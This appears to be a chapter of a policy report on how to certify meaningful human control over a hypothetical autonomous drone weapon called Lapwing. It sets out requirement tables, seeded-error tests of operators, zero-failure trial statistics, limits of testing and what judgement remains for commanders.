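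Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues developed their four properties for automated cars and hiring software. They hold that a system that completely lacks any one of them is not under meaningful human control, but that having all four does not guarantee such control. They set no thresholds, because deciding how much of each property is enough takes a detailed study of each case. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) likewise concludes that no simple checklist can capture the design of such control, which depends on people, machines and circumstances that change over time.

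This is a good reason not to certify "meaningful human control" as a whole. It is a weaker reason not to certify that Lapwing's operators catch at least 90% of seeded errors (mistakes planted in a test) over farmland in daylight. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), which takes up Cummings's call for certification, also recommends working on standards at this practical level rather than on the concept.

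A standard should set a separate minimum for each requirement of human control. A single score would be simpler to administer, but it would let good results on some requirements make up for failing another. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes a score with five weighted parts: understanding the system (0.25), predicting it (0.25), overriding it (0.30), having time to intervene (0.10) and auditing it afterwards (0.10). A weapon with zero for override and full marks for everything else would score 0.70, although nobody could stop it. The weights are only illustrative, and the paper reports finding no published basis for weighting these parts.

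### Requirements for one weapon

The table gives a possible set of requirements for Lapwing.

| Subject | Requirement (invented) | How testers check it |
|---|---|---|
| Approved conditions of use | Open farmland in daylight, no villages, no harvest under way, civilian survey less than 30 minutes old | Trials across these conditions |
| Type of target | Three listed models of tank | Trials with tanks, farm machinery and decoys |
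| Area and duration | Ten square kilometres, 30 minutes | Attempts to make the drones stray or overrun, including with false GPS signals |
| Number of engagements | Four, then a review of the results before another launch | Attempts to exceed the number |
| Information | The picture before the software's label; drone positions, age of the survey and quality of the link | Testers blank the screen and ask the operator about the scene |
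| Decision time | At least 30 seconds for each proposal | Trials at several speeds |
| Time to stop an attack | No more than 10 seconds after a hazard appears | Surprise hazards during a dive |
| Workload | Four drones and 20 proposals an hour for each operator | Trials at this rate at the end of a full shift |
| Catching errors | Each operator catches at least 90% of wrong proposals and accepts at least 90% of correct ones | Seeded errors |
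| Records | Pictures, labels, times, decisions and names | Investigators reconstruct a test strike from the records alone |
| Validity | Twelve months, or until a listed change | Audits |

A ministry could widen the approved conditions step by step. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends "task-based certification", in which a system is approved for one task at a time, much as a trainee is. Lapwing might be approved first for daylight and a year later for dusk.

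The limits on area, duration and number of engagements are the easiest to enforce. A small separate program can compare the drone's position, the clock and the engagement count with these limits, and disarm the charge if the drone exceeds any of them. The program's fixed rules make it easy to test, but it can't detect that the crew entered the wrong rectangle. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025) lists characteristics of human control proposed by Boutin and Woodcock, including that people define and validate a mission's objectives, targets and restrictions. For Lapwing, a second crew member could check the rectangle before launch.

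#### What the operator sees and how long they get

Van Diggelen and colleagues put eight soldiers in a virtual-reality search-and-rescue mission with unarmed robot dogs. Participants reported that not knowing what a robot was doing out of sight weakened their experience of control, and that they found it hard to tell friend from foe. These reports support showing a weapon operator where each drone is and what it is doing, though eight people's impressions of an unarmed robot can't establish what that operator needs. The HALO Act would also require timely feedback on the quality and sufficiency of the data a weapon relies on. Ana should be able to see, for example, that her picture is twelve seconds old.

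ARI has proposed a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exclusion for time-critical defences. A minimum stops an army from speeding up approvals without limit. But the officer who approved forty proposals in three minutes and twenty seconds would meet this one, because he or she spent five seconds on each.

It would be better to set the minimum review time by measuring how operators' performance changes with the time they have. Suppose Lapwing's operators catch 55% of seeded errors in 5 seconds, 80% in 15 and 92% in 30. The 90% requirement would then justify a minimum of 30 seconds. The ground station can keep the "approve" button locked until then, but this doesn't ensure that operators look at the picture while they wait.

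#### Time to stop an attack

An abort command is useful only if the operator can send it and the weapon can respond before impact. Suppose a car appears during a drone's dive. The operator takes four seconds to notice it and three to press the button, the signal takes one second to arrive, and the drone needs two seconds to turn away. At 40 metres a second, the drone travels 400 metres in those ten seconds, so the command will come too late if the drone is closer than that to impact when the car appears.

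In ten seconds, a car travelling at 60 km/h covers about 170 metres. When the drone passes the 400-metre mark, the operator needs to know that no traffic is within 170 metres of the edge of the blast. If the picture doesn't cover that much ground, the standard should require a wider view or a greater distance from roads. Testers should also base the limit on slow responses rather than the average, because about half of all responses may be slower than the average.

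Analysis on paper can find problems with control before an aircraft flies. The Department of Defense describes a study by Bowers and Thomas of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory safety processes, but the team found another 50 safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. Among other things, the team found that it was sometimes unclear how control passed between the human and the machine.

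The standard must also cover what happens when the link fails. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), a separate bill, would require fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control when a weapon is jammed or deceived, "when appropriate given system design". But an operator can't use a jammed radio link to take manual control. The HALO Act's rule is easier to test. Directive 3000.09 already has a ban on selecting new targets after losing the link, and the HALO Act would extend it to autonomous weapons. Lapwing goes further and abandons any attack in progress.

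#### Workload, records and changes

The number of approvals is a poor measure of control. Some of the eight soldiers told van Diggelen and colleagues that human control mattered but should not increase their workload by requiring them to approve many of the robot's activities. The researchers then looked for decisions that people could make beforehand. Lapwing's crew, for instance, could approve search routes before launch so that the operator could concentrate on targets. The estimates discussed earlier of how many vehicles one person can supervise give testers a starting point, but the limit should come from trials in which several proposals arrive at once.

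Records put the fourth property into practice. They should link each strike to the person who approved it, the picture and label that person saw, how long they took to decide, and the people who set the limits and accepted the software. Because the explosion destroys the drone's memory, the ground station has to keep the data. A good test is to ask investigators who weren't at a staged strike to explain it from the records.

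The HALO Act lists much the same triggers for a new review as Directive 3000.09, from algorithms to enemy countermeasures, but its only test is whether they "materially differ". For Lapwing, the list should also include the camera, the screen layout, the operators' training and the number of drones per operator, since a change in any of these could make an operator like Ana act like Ben. The standard should also define "materially". For example, it might require a new certificate if an update changes the label on more than one in 1,000 pictures in a fixed test set.

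Soldiers can also change how they use a weapon without altering it. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, which crews learned to use against moving vehicles. This new use was helpful, but the original tests could not have shown how the bomb would perform against moving targets. If crews start using Lapwing at the edges of villages, its certificate should not cover that use, even though every part of the weapon is the same.

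### Testing the people

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes a range of tests, from checklists (an auditor confirms, for example, that a stop button exists) to experiments that measure whether people detect errors, step in when necessary and override the machine correctly. Ana and Ben would pass the same checklist, and only an experiment could show the difference between them. Experiments cost more, however, and require expertise in user studies.

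According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), catching errors depends on whether they are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. Testers should check these separately because they need different remedies. If a tractor under a net looks exactly like a tank on Ben's screen, training him won't help, and Lapwing needs a better camera or a second source of information. If Ben recognizes the tractor but the abort command arrives late, the fault is in the link.

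The right test also depends on the operator's role. The Department of Defense advises testers to focus on the interface when a human is in the loop, and on alerts and the human's response to them when a human is on the loop. When nobody is in the loop, it advises them to check that the system operates reliably within the intent of the person who gave the order.

Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest three measures for laboratory trials. Testers use questionnaires and interviews to record how much control people feel they have. They also assess whether decision-makers had enough expertise, time and awareness of the situation to make the right decisions. Afterwards, testers ask team members whether they find the team's decisions ethically appropriate. The feeling of control is the least reliable measure, because Ben may feel fully in control while he approves tractors as targets. The other two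 can reveal problems that a catch rate misses, such as an operator who identifies every tank correctly but never looks for people nearby.

An operator who rejects everything would catch every error, so Lapwing's operators must also accept 90% of correct proposals. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, faced the same problem with software that estimates shoppers' ages. They set the software's threshold so that it caught every under-age person in the test, then measured how many adults it let through without a check. In one simulation with 600 under-age samples, 71% of adults got through.

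Much of this work hasn't started. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) describes meaningful human control as "not yet a validated interface" and puts tests of override and abort mechanisms with real operators in 2029–2030. It argues that only defence agencies with access to such operators can run these tests.

### What proof costs

Suppose the standard requires that Lapwing and its operator together attack the wrong object in fewer than 1% of cases. A trial is one staged encounter with a tank or something that could be mistaken for one, and a failure is an approved attack on the wrong object. The number of trials follows from a few steps:

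1. Imagine a system that only just misses the requirement, with an error rate of exactly 1%. Its chance of getting through one trial without a failure is 0.99.
2. If the trials are independent, its chance of getting through *N* of them is 0.99 multiplied by itself *N* times, or 0.99<sup>N</sup>.
3. Testers want such a system to pass no more than 5% of the time, so they need 0.99<sup>N</sup> ≤ 0.05.
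4. Taking logarithms gives *N* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.07, which rounds up to 299 trials.

Ivrissimtzis and colleagues give the general formula, in which *c* is the confidence required and *p* is the highest acceptable failure rate:

N = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

The same formula applies to the operator if each seeded error counts as a trial and each miss counts as a failure. To show that Ana catches at least 90% of seeded errors, testers set *p* at 0.10, which means she must catch 29 in a row.

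| Claim, at 95% confidence | Trials with no failure | Trials if one failure is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The system's error rate is below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| The system's error rate is below 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |
| The operator catches at least 90% of seeded errors | 29 | 46 |

If each trial takes 20 minutes, 299 trials take about 100 hours and 2,995 take about 1,000, so a requirement ten times as strict takes roughly ten times as long to test.

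A good system can also easily fail the test. With Ana, Lapwing's error rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, but its chance of completing 299 trials without a failure is only 22%. With Ben, the chance is practically zero. Allowing one failure in 473 trials raises the chance with Ana to 32%. To have a good chance of passing, a system has to be far better than the standard requires. One with an error rate of 0.1% would complete 299 trials without a failure about 74% of the time.

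"95% confidence" means that a weapon whose error rate is at or above the limit would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that a weapon that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough. If the manufacturer can repeat the test, a weapon with an error rate of exactly 1% has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, so the certifying body must see every attempt, including abandoned ones.

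These numbers also apply only to the mixture of conditions in the trials. To show an error rate below 1% for each combination of season (summer or winter), sky (sunny or cloudy) and tank (bare or camouflaged), testers need eight sets of 299 trials, or 2,392. The Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, clutter, enemy action and other factors. Testers can run thousands of simulated trials overnight, but a simulated tractor has only the features its programmers gave it. CNAS (2024) therefore recommends that test plans state when testers will use simulation and how they will validate it.

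The Pentagon's revised Directive 3000.09 uses "sufficient confidence" where the earlier version used "ensure", a change Paul Scharre notes in CNAS (2023) and calls softer. The new wording is also more realistic, because no finite number of trials can ensure anything, but the directive doesn't quantify "sufficient confidence".

### Where the numbers mislead

The formula assumes that the chance of failure will be the same in battle as in the trials, but an enemy will try to raise it. The Department of Defense gives the example of a self-driving vehicle whose software might brake for a certain shade of red instead of for stop signs. If Lapwing's software has learned to look for a shade of green, the enemy can repaint its tanks or leave green tractors where the drones will find them. A weakness that appears once in 1,000 random encounters can appear in every encounter once the enemy knows about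 it.

The usual remedy is adversarial testing, in which a team plays the enemy and tries to fool the weapon before and after it enters service. This can uncover weaknesses that ordinary trials miss. But the team will try only the tricks it can think of, and the department acknowledges that its assumptions about the enemy may be wrong. Testers also can't calculate a failure rate from the results, because nobody knows how likely the enemy is to find the same trick.

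#### Trials that repeat each other

Suppose testers fly Lapwing ten times over each of 30 fields and see no failures. If the result depends entirely on the field, they have effectively done 30 trials, not 300, and can claim only that the error rate is below about 10%. Choosing fields, seasons, crews and targets at random from those expected in use makes the trials more independent. However, nobody can list every factor that affects the result or know where the next war will be fought.

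Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied what an assessor may conclude when trial results might be correlated. In one example, the assessor starts out 75% confident that a safety system fails no more than once in 100,000 uses, and wants to show that it fails no more than once in 10,000. As successful trials accumulate, the minimum confidence the evidence justifies first rises, then falls. A very long run of successes can mean that the tests are too easy or that the testers are failing to notice failures. In some of their scenarios, a few failures support more confidence than no failures.

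Lapwing's testers could check their trials by secretly giving some drones faulty software and seeing whether the trials expose it. This would show whether the trials can detect those faults, but not whether they would detect others.

#### Identical weapons

An error rate for one drone doesn't show how likely many drones are to fail together. If an army launches a hundred drones and each has an independent 1% chance of attacking the wrong object, it should expect about one wrong strike. But drones with the same software may all make the same mistake on the same day, for example because farmers have covered their hay bales with a new kind of netting. If this happens on one day in a hundred, all hundred drones attack the wrong object that day and none do on the other 99. The average is the same in both cases, and testers can't tell them apart from 299 trials with single drones.

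Lapwing's limit of four engagements before a review is meant to address this problem. An army can also launch drones in stages and have a different program check each proposal. But a low limit makes the weapon less useful against a mass of tanks, and two programs trained on the same pictures may make the same mistakes. Ana might also catch the error, but a hundred drones need 25 operators, and the same netting may mislead all of them.

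#### Operators and rare errors

Testing an operator takes longer when the machine makes fewer errors. At 20 proposals an hour, Ana encounters 29 errors in about 29 hours if 5% of proposals are wrong, but needs 290 hours if only one in 200 is. Testers will be tempted to shorten the test to about six hours by making every fourth proposal wrong. But someone who has just caught an error will look harder at the next proposal, so Ana's score could be a poor guide to how carefully she checks proposals during a quiet week in which nothing goes wrong.

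One remedy is to keep seeding errors during normal duty. Airport security similarly adds images of weapons to scans of real bags. Seeding gives the ministry a continuing measure of each operator's performance and keeps errors common enough for operators to expect them. The certificate would then depend on the seeding, and an army that stopped it to save time would be using an untested arrangement. Seeding is also risky in combat. The station must make it impossible to fire at a false target, and an operator who suspects a test may reject a real target.

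Averages across operators can also be misleading. If nine operators catch 98% of errors and the tenth catches 20%, the group averages just over 90%. The standard should therefore require each operator to be tested, which again multiplies the amount of testing needed.

#### New software

Test results support a claim about reliability only for the version tested, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes of autonomous vehicles. With an update every two weeks, running 299 trials on each version would take a test team 50 hours a week. Running each new version on a fixed set of recorded pictures takes much less time and will catch many unintended changes, but it won't catch errors on objects that aren't in the set, including any the enemy introduced last month. Strong evidence from earlier versions and from the design process can reduce the number of new trials, but only if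 the assessor has good reason to think that the update did not change the tested behaviour.

Another approach is to approve use in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this could work for airliners. Flight tests can't show that a new type will fly for decades without a software failure, but they may justify confidence in the first six months with a small fleet. If no failure occurs in that time, the experience supports flying more aircraft for the next six months.

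A ministry could approve 20 Lapwings for one region on the same principle. But an army may never find out that a drone hit a tractor behind enemy lines, whereas airlines learn quickly when an aircraft crashes. Six months without a known failure could simply mean that nobody checked. Civilians would also bear much of the risk during this period, so the first approval should be for the areas with the fewest civilians.

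### What remains for the commander

A certificate concerns many attacks in a class of circumstances, but the law also asks about this attack in these circumstances.

| What a certificate can establish beforehand | What someone must judge at the time |
|---|---|
| How often the software mistakes farm machinery for tanks over open farmland | Whether today's farmland is enough like the farmland in the trials |
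| That the screen shows the age of the civilian survey | Whether people have arrived since the survey |
| That Ana catches at least 90% of seeded errors at the end of a full shift | Whether she is fit to work after a night of shelling |
| That a stop command works within 10 seconds | Whether to give it |
| How far the blast and fragments reach | Whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive for this tank |

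Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish "prior control", which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from "real-time control", which they exercise when it arises. Because of the trade-off described earlier between time to think and up-to-date information, they recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for late adjustments. Certification suits the decisions made in advance. It can also establish that the equipment for late adjustments works, but someone still has to decide which adjustments to make.

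Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues think that the moral limits on a system will always be somewhat blurred, and that people should be able to decide consciously when it may go beyond them. For a weapon, that freedom should mostly be limited to preventing attacks, like the supervisor's power to stop them. A commander who sees combine harvesters in the fields a week early should be able to cancel a launch that the certificate permits. But no test evidence supports using Lapwing in a village, so a commander who wants to do that should at least need permission from someone outside the battle who has seen the test results.

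Suppose that at noon Lapwing finds one of the listed models of tank against the wall of a farmhouse with washing on the line. Ana correctly confirms that it is a tank, and Lapwing has met every requirement in its certificate. Whether there were 299 perfect trials or 2,995, Ana or her commander must still make the same judgement as with the tank beside a clinic.
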